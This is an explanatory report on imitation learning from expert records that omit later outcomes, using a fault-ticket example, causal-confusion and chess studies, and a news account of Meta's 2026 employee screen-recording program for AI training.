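# Imitating Experts From Records That Never Show What Happened Afterward

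## What do records of expert work show, and what do they leave out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of people or other programs that already have it. The idea goes back to the late 1980s and a driving system called ALVINN, which turned camera images directly into steering commands. Developers now want to use the same method to build AI agents, which are programs that operate software and carry out tasks with many steps. The records that might train these agents come from offices, hospitals and software teams.

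A record of expert work usually contains what the expert saw and did, but it often ends before anyone could tell whether the action was good. A doctor records a prescription on the day of the visit, and it may take months to learn whether the drug helped.

### A log of computer faults

Suppose a company's engineers handle tickets, each reporting that an online service has stopped responding. The engineer can restart the service, which is quick and often clears the symptom, or find and fix the cause, which takes longer. The log for each ticket ends when the engineer closes the ticket.

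| | Restart the service | Fix the cause | All tickets | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tickets | 80% | 20% | 100% | Yes |
| Ticket closed the same day | 95% | 60% | 88% | Yes |
| Fault stays away for 30 days | 50% | 90% | 58% | No |

The near result is what an observer can see by the time the recorded episode ends, in this case whether the ticket is closed the same day. The later outcome is whether the fault stays away for thirty days. Of the 1,000 tickets, the engineers close 880 the same day, 760 with restarts and 120 with fixes. Of the same 1,000, the fault stays away for thirty days in 580, 400 with restarts and 180 with fixes. A manager with only the log would see an 88% success rate, because the other 420 faults come back after the log ends.

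The two measures also rank the actions in opposite order. Restarting is ahead by 35 percentage points on the near result and behind by 40 on the later outcome. (Assume for now that engineers restart and fix the same mix of faults, so that the difference in results is due to the action and not to the fault.)

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe such problems in a common vocabulary. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from stored data, give the standard definitions, which come down to six terms:

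- A *state* is the situation in which someone has to act, written $s \in \mathcal{S}$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible situations. For a ticket it might consist of the error message, the name of the service and the time of day.
- An *action* is what the person or program does there, $a \in \mathcal{A}$. The engineers have two, restart and fix.
- A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The engineers' policy is $\pi(\text{restart} \mid s) = 0.8$ and $\pi(\text{fix} \mid s) = 0.2$.
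- A *reward* is a number that scores how good a result is, $r(s, a)$.
- A *value function* is the reward to expect from here on, $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t) \mid s_0 = s\right]$. The variant $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ fixes the first action as well as the starting state.
- A *demonstration log* is a stored list of the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took, $\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$.

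In the value function, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that might happen under the policy, $H$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. A ticket involves a single decision, so with no discounting the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. Let the reward be 1 for same-day closure and 0 otherwise. Then $Q$ is 0.95 for a restart and 0.60 for a fix, and the value of the engineers' policy is the average of the two, weighted by how often they choose each:

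$$V = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88.$$

If the reward is instead 1 when a fault does not recur within 30 days, the two $Q$ values become 0.50 and 0.90, and $V$ falls to 0.58, even though the engineers have done nothing differently. The reward defines what counts as doing the job well. A raw log contains only events, so a person has to decide which of them should earn a reward.

Someone scoring expert work from a log can score only the events it contains. If the log ends when the ticket is closed, the total leaves out a later reward that arrives on day 30, and no calculation on the log alone can recover it. Discounting can have a similar effect even when the record is complete. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, a reward on day 30 counts for about 4% of its undiscounted value.

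Two ways of learning from a log come up throughout this report. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded action from the recorded state. It does this by supervised learning, which means fitting the policy to examples with known answers. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log to look for the policy that earns the most reward, without trying any new actions.

*State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (2025) defines the data for behavioral cloning as pairs $(s, a)$ of a state and an action, and the data for offline reinforcement learning as tuples $(s, a, s', r)$, which add the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. A demonstration log that records only states and actions is therefore enough for cloning but not for offline reinforcement learning. Some logs also include the next state, which shows an action's immediate effect, such as a service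 responding again after a restart, but not its effect a month later.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the reward in imitation learning as often "either unavailable or unused". It is unavailable if a company has no record of which faults returned, and unused if the company has a perfect record but trains its program only on states and actions. Training is outcome-blind in both cases, since it uses no information about what the recorded actions led to, but only the company with the record could do better using data it already has.

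### Four ways for an outcome to be missing

The ticket log does not include the 30-day result. Several different facts about the company could explain this, and they would need different remedies.

Perhaps nobody measured the outcome. The company does not monitor the service after a ticket is closed, and users who encounter the fault again reload the page without reporting it. No record exists of whether the fault returned. The company can start measuring outcomes, which will help with future tickets.

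Someone may also have measured the outcome later, in another system. For example, the fault returns on day 12, a monitoring program raises an alarm, and a different engineer opens a new ticket. The company now has a record of how the first engineer's restart turned out, but the database holding it has no link to the first ticket. Someone with access to both could join the two records. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the missing information about past actions already exists.

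Some outcomes exist only if the expert makes a particular choice, which researchers call selective labels. An engineer may learn the cause of a problem by looking for it, but not by just restarting the service. A "cause found" column would therefore have entries for at most the 20% of tickets that got a fix. Similarly, a hospital has biopsy results only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy.

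The last case is an action that no expert took. Suppose the engineers could also have restored the previous week's version of the software, but didn't in any of the 1,000 tickets. Every decision leaves some gap in the records: when the engineers chose a restart, nobody saw what a fix would have done for that ticket. But 200 other tickets did get a fix, and if those faults were similar, their average result can stand in for the missing one. The gap is deeper for the older version of the software because there are no tickets to average.

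A learning algorithm can still estimate the value of an action that never appears in the log by extrapolating from the actions it has data on. Estimates for rare actions also rely on extrapolation, to a lesser extent. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors in these estimates spread. Offline reinforcement learning commonly computes the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever comes next, an operation called a Bellman backup. If the estimate of what comes next is extrapolated and wrong, the error passes into the action's own value, and then into the estimates for earlier steps.

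One log can have several of these gaps at once, and filling one doesn't fill the others. For example, joining the monitoring data to the old tickets would supply the 30-day results of restarts and fixes, but it would add nothing about the older version of the software.

### Clinical records, driving logs and code histories

Real logs differ in what they mostly leave out. Clinical records contain symptoms, test results and the treatments that doctors chose. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list healthcare among the applications of imitation learning, with treatment decisions serving as the demonstrations. How the patient fared a year later may be recorded in another hospital's files or a register of deaths, or not recorded at all. Doctors also cannot try treatments at random to learn the missing outcomes. Levine and colleagues name healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where learning by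 trial is dangerous, and that danger is a large part of the reason to learn from existing records.

Driving logs pair camera images and other sensor readings with the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. They show more of an action's consequences than most records of expert work do, because many of those consequences occur within seconds and appear in the following frames. But careful drivers seldom swerve onto the verge or brake too late, so logs of their driving contain few examples of how those actions end or how to recover from them.

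A code history lists the changes programmers have made to a piece of software, each with its author, date and usually a short explanation. The state is the code before the change, and the action is the change itself. The immediate result is well recorded, because automatic tests pass or fail and a colleague accepts the change or sends it back. If the change causes a breakdown three weeks later, the report typically goes into a separate fault-tracking system and may not mention the change responsible.

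Screen and keystroke recordings are the most general of these logs, since they can cover almost any job done at a computer. The state is what is on the screen, and the action is the next click or keystroke. The recordings don't normally include what happens after the worker sends the email or submits the form. Anyone selecting the successful ones has to judge by what is visible in the recordings or find out separately how the work turned out.

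### Meta's recordings of its employees

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, may have made the largest publicly reported attempt to gather such recordings inside one company. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' work computers under the name Model Capability Initiative. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications and websites, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta told staff in an internal memo that they could help improve its models simply by doing their daily work. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a memo that agents would one day "primarily do the work", with staff guiding and checking them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.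 He also told staff that they could not opt out on a company laptop.

Meta's tool covered more than 200 applications and websites, and Meta acknowledged that it would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere, according to the Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). RTÉ noted that the sites included Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. One employee concluded from the tool's log files that it also had access to code changes, web addresses and whatever people copied and pasted, and other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the specific claims, so whether the data includes code changes remains in dispute.

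How much a missing later outcome would matter depends on what the recordings are for. Meta said it wanted examples of people doing things like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, because its models did them poorly. For that purpose, it is nearly enough to see the immediate result, such as whether the menu opens. The employee who analyzed the log files thought the data would support something more ambitious, an AI "that knows which dropdown to click, what to select" and what to do next. Even when a person operates the menu correctly, it may take weeks to learn whether they selected the right thing.

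Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason for recording the company's own staff. In a leaked recording quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he told employees that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. This is an argument for trusting the source instead of checking the results. Able people probably do choose better on average, but knowing that doesn't help separate their good choices from their bad ones, and the ticket log shows how far apart those can be within one competent team.

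By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program, and Meta began to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). On 22 June the company paused the whole program (Stan, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). An internal security notice had revealed that anyone at Meta could access data in some 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and information about performance. Meta said it was pausing the program while it investigated, and that it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026).

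In mid-September the program was still suspended, though not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). It is also unclear whether Meta ever linked the recordings to the results of the work.

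## How does copying actions pass on habits with unknown results?

Behavioral cloning adjusts a policy until it gives high probabilities to the actions the expert took. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the usual training objective as a sum of penalties, one for each recorded decision. For a log of $N$ decisions it is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

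This is the cloning loss, and training searches for the policy that minimizes it. A decision adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability approaches 0. Developers train language models with the same loss, treating the next piece of text as the action.

### The policy that minimizes the loss

Suppose the fault tickets all look alike to the learner, so that it has to settle on a single probability $p$ of restarting. The engineers restarted in 80% of cases, which makes the average penalty per ticket

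$$\frac{L(p)}{N} = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln (1-p).$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.8/p + 0.2/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.8$. The average penalty there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a policy that restarts half the time and 0.93 for one that restarts 99% of the time. So the policy with the lowest average penalty restarts exactly as often as the engineers did.

The same holds for any number of actions. With enough data, the average penalty in a given state equals the entropy of the expert's choices (how unpredictable they are) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's probabilities and the policy's. The learner can't change the entropy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

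A single log entry doesn't show how often an expert would choose each action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that an imitation learner receives only the action the expert chose, such as "turn right", and not how likely the expert was to choose it, such as 80%. The learner estimates that probability from many entries it treats as similar.

The formula doesn't depend on what happened after the action. Changing the 30-day results of all 1,000 tickets would leave the loss and the trained policy the same, and so would changing the same-day closures, which the log does contain. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) state two objectives in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The developer wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, but training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions. A high likelihood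 brings a high reward only to the extent that the expert's actions did.

### Two worlds with the same log

The following case shows why even a cleverer method can't work out from the log which habits are good. World A is the company from the original example. In World B, most faults are temporary network problems, and hurried repairs often introduce new faults.

| | World A | World B | In the log? |
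|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers restart | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Closed the same day after a restart | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| Closed the same day after a fix | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Fault stays away for 30 days after a restart | 50% | 90% | No |
| Fault stays away for 30 days after a fix | 90% | 50% | No |
| Fault stays away for 30 days, all tickets | 58% | 82% | No |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A learner that has only the log is a procedure for turning a log into a policy.
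2. The two worlds produce the same log.
3. So the learner returns the same policy in both. (If training involves chance, it returns each policy with the same probability in both.)
4. The best policy in World A is always to fix, and the best policy in World B is always to restart.
5. So no learner that has only the log can find the best policy in both worlds.

A policy that restarts with probability $p$ keeps the fault away in a fraction $0.9 - 0.4p$ of tickets in World A and $0.5 + 0.4p$ in World B. These fractions add up to 1.4 for any $p$, so improving the result in one world worsens it by the same amount in the other. Restarting half the time guarantees 70% in either world, and no policy can guarantee more. A cloned policy restarts 80% of the time because the engineers did.

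Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) prove a general version of this point in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. If the reward is missing from the data, the data cannot determine how well a policy would perform, even with infinitely many examples. They also prove that if the learner has all the information that influenced the expert's action, a copy of the expert's action probabilities performs as well as the expert. The cloned policy would match the engineers' 58% in World A and their 82% in World B, although nobody with only the log could tell which figure it had achieved.

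The engineers' preference for restarting is therefore harmful in World A and sound in World B. It would serve no purpose in a world where the results of both actions lasted equally well. Cloning would pass it on unchanged in all three worlds.

### Learners that have more than the log

The learner often has information from outside the log. Many agents start as language models already trained on a large body of text, some of which explains that a restart can clear a symptom without removing its cause. Such a model has some information that favors World A.

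Cloning makes poor use of what a model learned before training on the log. If the log shows restarts on 80% of tickets, the loss is lowest when the model also chooses a restart 80% of the time, so with enough tickets it ends up near 80% even if it started at 30%. Earlier knowledge has more influence in situations the log barely covers, or if training stops early. Developers could use it more directly by having the model evaluate each recorded action before they decide whether to train on it. But what a model learned from manuals is general. It may include the fact that restarts often fix a fault only temporarily, but not whether this company's faults are mostly passing network problems.

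Later entries in the same log can also reveal the outcome. When a fault comes back, somebody may open a new ticket for the same service. World A would then produce 420 repeat tickets for every 1,000 originals and World B only 180, so the logs would differ and the second premise would be false.

Cloning on individual tickets would miss the difference. A model that received each service's whole history as its state could pick up the pattern of repeats, but the loss would reward it only for predicting what the engineers did next. If they usually switched to a fix after the third failure, the model would learn to switch at that point too. To treat the repeats as outcomes, someone has to connect each one to the earlier action it followed.

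### Is the expert's choice itself evidence?

One objection to the two-worlds argument is that engineers have reasons for restarting, so if four out of five of them would restart, restarting is probably a good idea.

Inverse reinforcement learning turns this reply into a method. It looks for the reward that would explain the expert's behavior, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the goal as finding a cost function under which the expert is "uniquely optimal". A common and more forgiving version assumes that experts choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. The engineers chose restarts four times as often as fixes, so the method would infer that

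$$Q(\text{restart}) - Q(\text{fix}) = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.39}{\beta}.$$

For any positive $\beta$, this ranks restarting above fixing, which is right in World B and wrong in World A. The extra information came from assuming that the engineers tend to be right, and we can't check that assumption from the log.

The strength of the engineers' choice as evidence depends on how they came to make it. Let $r$ be the probability that a team like theirs favors the action that keeps faults away longer. Someone who starts with even odds on the two worlds and then learns that the team favors restarts should give World B a probability of $r$. Copying the team is a good bet if $r$ is 0.9, but if $r$ is 0.5, the team's preference doesn't help tell the two worlds apart.

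Research on human judgment gives some idea of what makes $r$ high. Kahneman and Klein (2009) came from schools of psychology known for disagreeing. Kahneman's studied biases in judgment, and Klein's studied the skill of experienced people making decisions on the job. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, which applies their conditions to sport, adds that learning the regularities takes enough experience and "timely and reliable feedback". It also notes that Kahneman and Klein rated medicine and firefighting as fields where intuition has fairly high validity.

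Judging a log by profession alone is too coarse, though, because one person can get good feedback on some decisions and none on others. An emergency doctor sees within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. Similarly, the engineers learn within hours whether a restart has cleared the symptom. If the fault returns on day 12, a colleague may get the new ticket, and the engineer who chose the restart learns nothing from it.

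In that case $r$ could fall to 0.5. The feedback the engineers get favors restarts by 35 percentage points in both worlds, so they would learn from experience to restart as readily in World A as in World B. If the two worlds are equally likely, they would favor the better action only half the time. Incentives can have the same effect on engineers who know that the faults return. If their manager judges them on same-day closures, inverse reinforcement learning may correctly recover the reward they were pursuing, but that reward will be the wrong one for the company.

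So the reply is good for logs of experts who saw how their decisions turned out and had reason to care, but it fails when the experts, like the learner, couldn't see the outcome. Before training on a log, a developer can check which case applies by asking the engineers whether they usually hear about repeat faults.

### Always taking the most likely action

The policy that minimizes the loss restarts 80% of the time, but an agent using it may restart more often. Developers often have an agent always take the most likely action instead of choosing at random according to the policy's probabilities. With the ticket policy, the agent then restarts in every case.

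| | Restarts | Closed the same day | Fault stays away for 30 days (World A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose according to the probabilities | 80% | 88% | 58% |
| Always take the most likely action | 100% | 95% | 50% |

The change causes 80 more faults to return for every 1,000 tickets. But the company's measure would improve from 88% to 95%, so a manager would have good reason to think the agent was outperforming the engineers.

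Intermediate settings have a smaller effect. Language models usually have a temperature setting, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$, the 80% becomes $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or 94%, and the share of faults that don't return falls to about 52%. Some training methods cause the amplification during training. The simplest cloning loss that Foster and colleagues describe counts the decisions where the policy and the expert disagree. A policy that always restarts disagrees with the engineers on only 20% of tickets, which is the lowest rate possible if the tickets look alike.

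Amplification also helps when the most common action is a good one. In World B, the same change would remove the engineers' occasional unhelpful repairs, raising the share of faults that stay fixed from 82% to 90%. Researchers have looked for both effects in models trained on chess games and on code.

The effect also depends on where the 80% comes from. If engineers always restart for one error message and always fix the cause for another, and the log records the message, then the most likely action is what they would have done, and the habit isn't amplified. Amplification occurs only when engineers chose differently in situations that the learner can't tell apart. It can then become permanent, because an agent that never fixes a cause produces a log with no fixes in it, and a company that retrained its next agent on that log would have no examples of the better action.

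### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The clone described so far copies the engineers exactly, so its only faults are theirs. A clone can also differ from the engineers in ways that add new faults.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate one of them with a car. A camera films the road and the dashboard while a person drives, and a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, since a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. A policy can therefore get a low loss by braking when the light is on. Once that policy controls the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on. Covering the dashboard in the training images gives a better driver, even though it removes information.

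The ticket log could mislead a clone in the same way. Suppose the logging software saves its description of the service a few seconds late, after the status has changed to "restarting". A clone could then learn to restart only services whose status is already "restarting".

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the others but earned lower scores when they played.

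That result matters for anyone who evaluates a clone on held-out data, the usual test in supervised learning. Wang and colleagues, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reproduce, found the same reversal in a realistic driving video game. A policy given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (0.83 against 0.99). When driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269, in the study's units) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision figures varied a great deal.

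Wen and colleagues traced many such failures to policies learning to repeat the previous action, a shortcut they call the copycat problem. A driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once in this sequence, when the light changes, so it has almost perfect accuracy even though it never drives off.

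To test whether clones learn to repeat their own past actions, researchers cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the error in predicting the clone's next action was about an eighth of the error for the expert. The more predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some clones of a running robot never started to move. An agent that works through long computer tasks could have the same weakness, since people at a keyboard also repeat an action many times before switching to another.

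De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. One way to search is to run the network with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward, which took tens of trial runs on the two control tasks. The other is to ask the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. This worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, and the researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. Only the first method worked on all the tasks, and it relies on outcomes, which the ticket log doesn't have.

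Wen and colleagues use only the demonstrations. They train the network to discard information about the previous action, except for information that action shares with the next one. *Object-Aware Regularization* also needs no data on outcomes. It hides whole objects in the image at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, this raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's. The median rose much less, from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average.

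### Information that only the expert had

Causal confusion comes from giving the learner irrelevant information. The opposite problem is hidden context, where the expert acted on information that the log doesn't contain. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who hears another car honk, while the learner has only the video.

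Zhang and colleagues analyze a case in which drones film a highway from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind uses to decide whether to accelerate. In their simplified model, every quantity is 0 or 1. The right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light, and the light is on half the time regardless of the traffic. Drivers who can see the light always choose correctly and score 1. In the drone's data their choices look random, so a clone that matches their frequencies exactly picks either action with equal probability and scores 0.5, no matter how much footage it is trained on.

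This is the exception to their earlier result that a faithful copy performs as well as the expert. They then prove exactly when copying can succeed despite missing information. The learner needs recorded facts that account for every connection between the expert's action and the result, other than the effect of the action itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to whether accelerating was a good idea, the clone could succeed without it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to sequences of actions, and includes another driving example where the demonstrator scores 1 and no policy available to the learner scores more than 0.5.

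A variation on the ticket log shows the damage in more familiar terms. Suppose that 20% of faults come from a failing disk, that a colleague in the data center phones the engineer whenever this happens, and that the engineers fix exactly those tickets and restart the rest. The log doesn't mention the calls. A clone fixes 20% of tickets at random, so it treats 4% of all tickets as failing disks correctly, restarts another 16% that have failing disks, and carries out needless repairs on a further 16%. It has the engineers' frequencies exactly right and gives the wrong treatment to 32% of tickets. If it always takes the most likely action, it gets only 20% wrong, but these include every failing disk. (The missing calls would also distort any comparison of how well restarts and fixes work.)

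Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a further complication for models that generate a sequence of actions and predict what comes next from what they have already generated. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not on what the expert was told, opens each box half the time. After opening box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1 because the opened box always held the prize in its training data, but the correct probability is still one half.

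The model mistakenly treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it, and therefore as evidence of what the expert knew. If $\theta$ is the position of the prize and $a$ is the choice of box, the model computes $P(\theta \mid a)$, which is 1 for the box it opened, when it should compute $P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a))$, which is 1/2. In causal inference, "do" means that someone set the action from outside, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. A ticket agent could make the same mistake. After starting a repair by chance, it could act as though the disk were failing, order a replacement, and record a failing disk in its closing note.

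The problem disappears if the observations contain the missing fact, for instance if the error message names the disk. Otherwise the model must learn about the situation only from the effects of its actions, and Ortega and colleagues show that this requires knowing which variables cause which. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) presents a more practical method, in which the policy uses the history of the task to infer part of what the expert knew. This method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. But histories also make copycats possible, so a developer who adds them to recover hidden context has to check that the agent isn't just repeating its own actions.

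### Small errors over long tasks

A ticket involves a single decision, but many tasks involve dozens, and each action affects the situation for the next. A clone that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the task has $T$ steps, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the *expert* encounters. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then the clone $\hat{\pi}$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

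$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

The bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length because it adds up the damage from a first mistake at each possible step. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most about $\epsilon$, and in the worst case every step from then on costs 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1 for a task of 10 steps and 100 for a task of 100 steps, which would mean failing at every step. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the expected extra cost over 100 steps would be only 1. On some tasks, the damage does grow with the square of the length.

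*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by cloning the expert. The clone then attempts the task, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and trains a new clone. Repeating this cycle adds the situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to. The bound on how much worse the clone does than the expert becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterward, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the clones themselves reach. If $u = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a task of 100 steps has a bound of about 2 instead of 100.

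In a racing game whose track floats in space, ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the human driver's laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues report that with DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data never showed what to do right next to one.

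DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer questions, so it can't be used when the people in the log have left the company. It also just adds more of the expert's choices to the data, without their outcomes. An engineer who answers questions about the agent's tickets will recommend a restart 80% of the time in either world, and the agent will learn the habit more thoroughly.

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary cloning has a better guarantee than the older analysis suggested. They ask how often the clone departs from the expert *anywhere* in an episode, since the loss in total reward can't exceed this probability times the range $R$ of possible totals. An error rate of 1% per step sounds low, but if the errors are independent, it means a departure in 63% of 100-step episodes. Training on the logarithmic loss reduces the probability of a departure in proportion to the number of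 recorded episodes $n$, however long the episodes are. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the loss of reward is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R \, \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 episodes, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone falls short of the expert by at most 0.014, whether the task has 10 steps or 1,000. If instead every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ grows with the length of the task, and so does the bound, but in proportion to the length and not to its square.

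The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task, which is generally true when one network makes the decisions at every step. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as the engineers do, the worst-case gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general. The racing results don't contradict this, because the controller there was a simple linear formula reading a 25-by-19-pixel image and probably couldn't have matched the human driver however many laps it trained on. DAgger can help in such cases, because a learner that can't copy the expert everywhere does better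 to concentrate on the situations it will reach.

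## What evidence is there that trained models copy experts' mistakes?

A clone that samples its actions from its learned probabilities should repeat each mistake about as often as the experts made it. Researchers can test this by comparing how often a mistake occurs in the training data with how often the model makes it. A better test would be to change how often the mistake occurs in the data and see whether the model's rate changes to match.

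A model can make the same mistake as the experts it was trained on without having copied it from them. Some problems lead almost anyone to the same wrong answer, and a weak model may give that answer even if it never appeared in the training data. Most published studies measure only the model's mistakes, so they don't show whether the model copied them.

### Predicting chess players' moves

Chess is convenient for studying this question because websites store every move of every game and a strong chess program can evaluate each one. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the next move a person would make. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players in one narrow band of skill. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average rating is about 1525.

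The researchers then tested each network on about 500,000 positions from every band. A typical Maia network's accuracy peaked at 51% to 53% of moves, on players close to the level it had learned from. The best version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, matched 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched 46%. Weakening these programs made them lose more games without making them play like weaker people.

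Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. A weak version of Leela makes many mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. Since Maia uses Leela's network design, much of its advantage probably comes from learning from human games. Some comes from other changes, such as showing Maia the previous six moves by each player, which added about 3 percentage points. This is good evidence of copying, but the researchers measured only whether Maia's first choice matched each player's move, not whether Maia blunders as often as its players do.

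Maia has also learned human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia more often than Leela captures pieces, gives check and castles, all of which are known human preferences. It doesn't show people's documented reluctance to move pieces backward.

Every network was less accurate on bad moves than on good ones. *Maia-2* (2024), a paper on a later version of the model, explains that bad moves are harder to predict because they are more random. If ten players make ten different mistakes in the same position, a single prediction can match at most one of them.

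### A model that beat the players it learned from

Another chess experiment seems to show the opposite of copying. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on written game records, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths.

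At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always takes its most likely option, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first roughly 500 points above the best player in its data. The third model didn't surpass the best player in its data, and none of the three did at a temperature of 1.

The mathematics explains why temperature matters. Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to the data, and expert $i$ follows the policy $\pi_i$. The policy that minimizes the cloning loss is their average,

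$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

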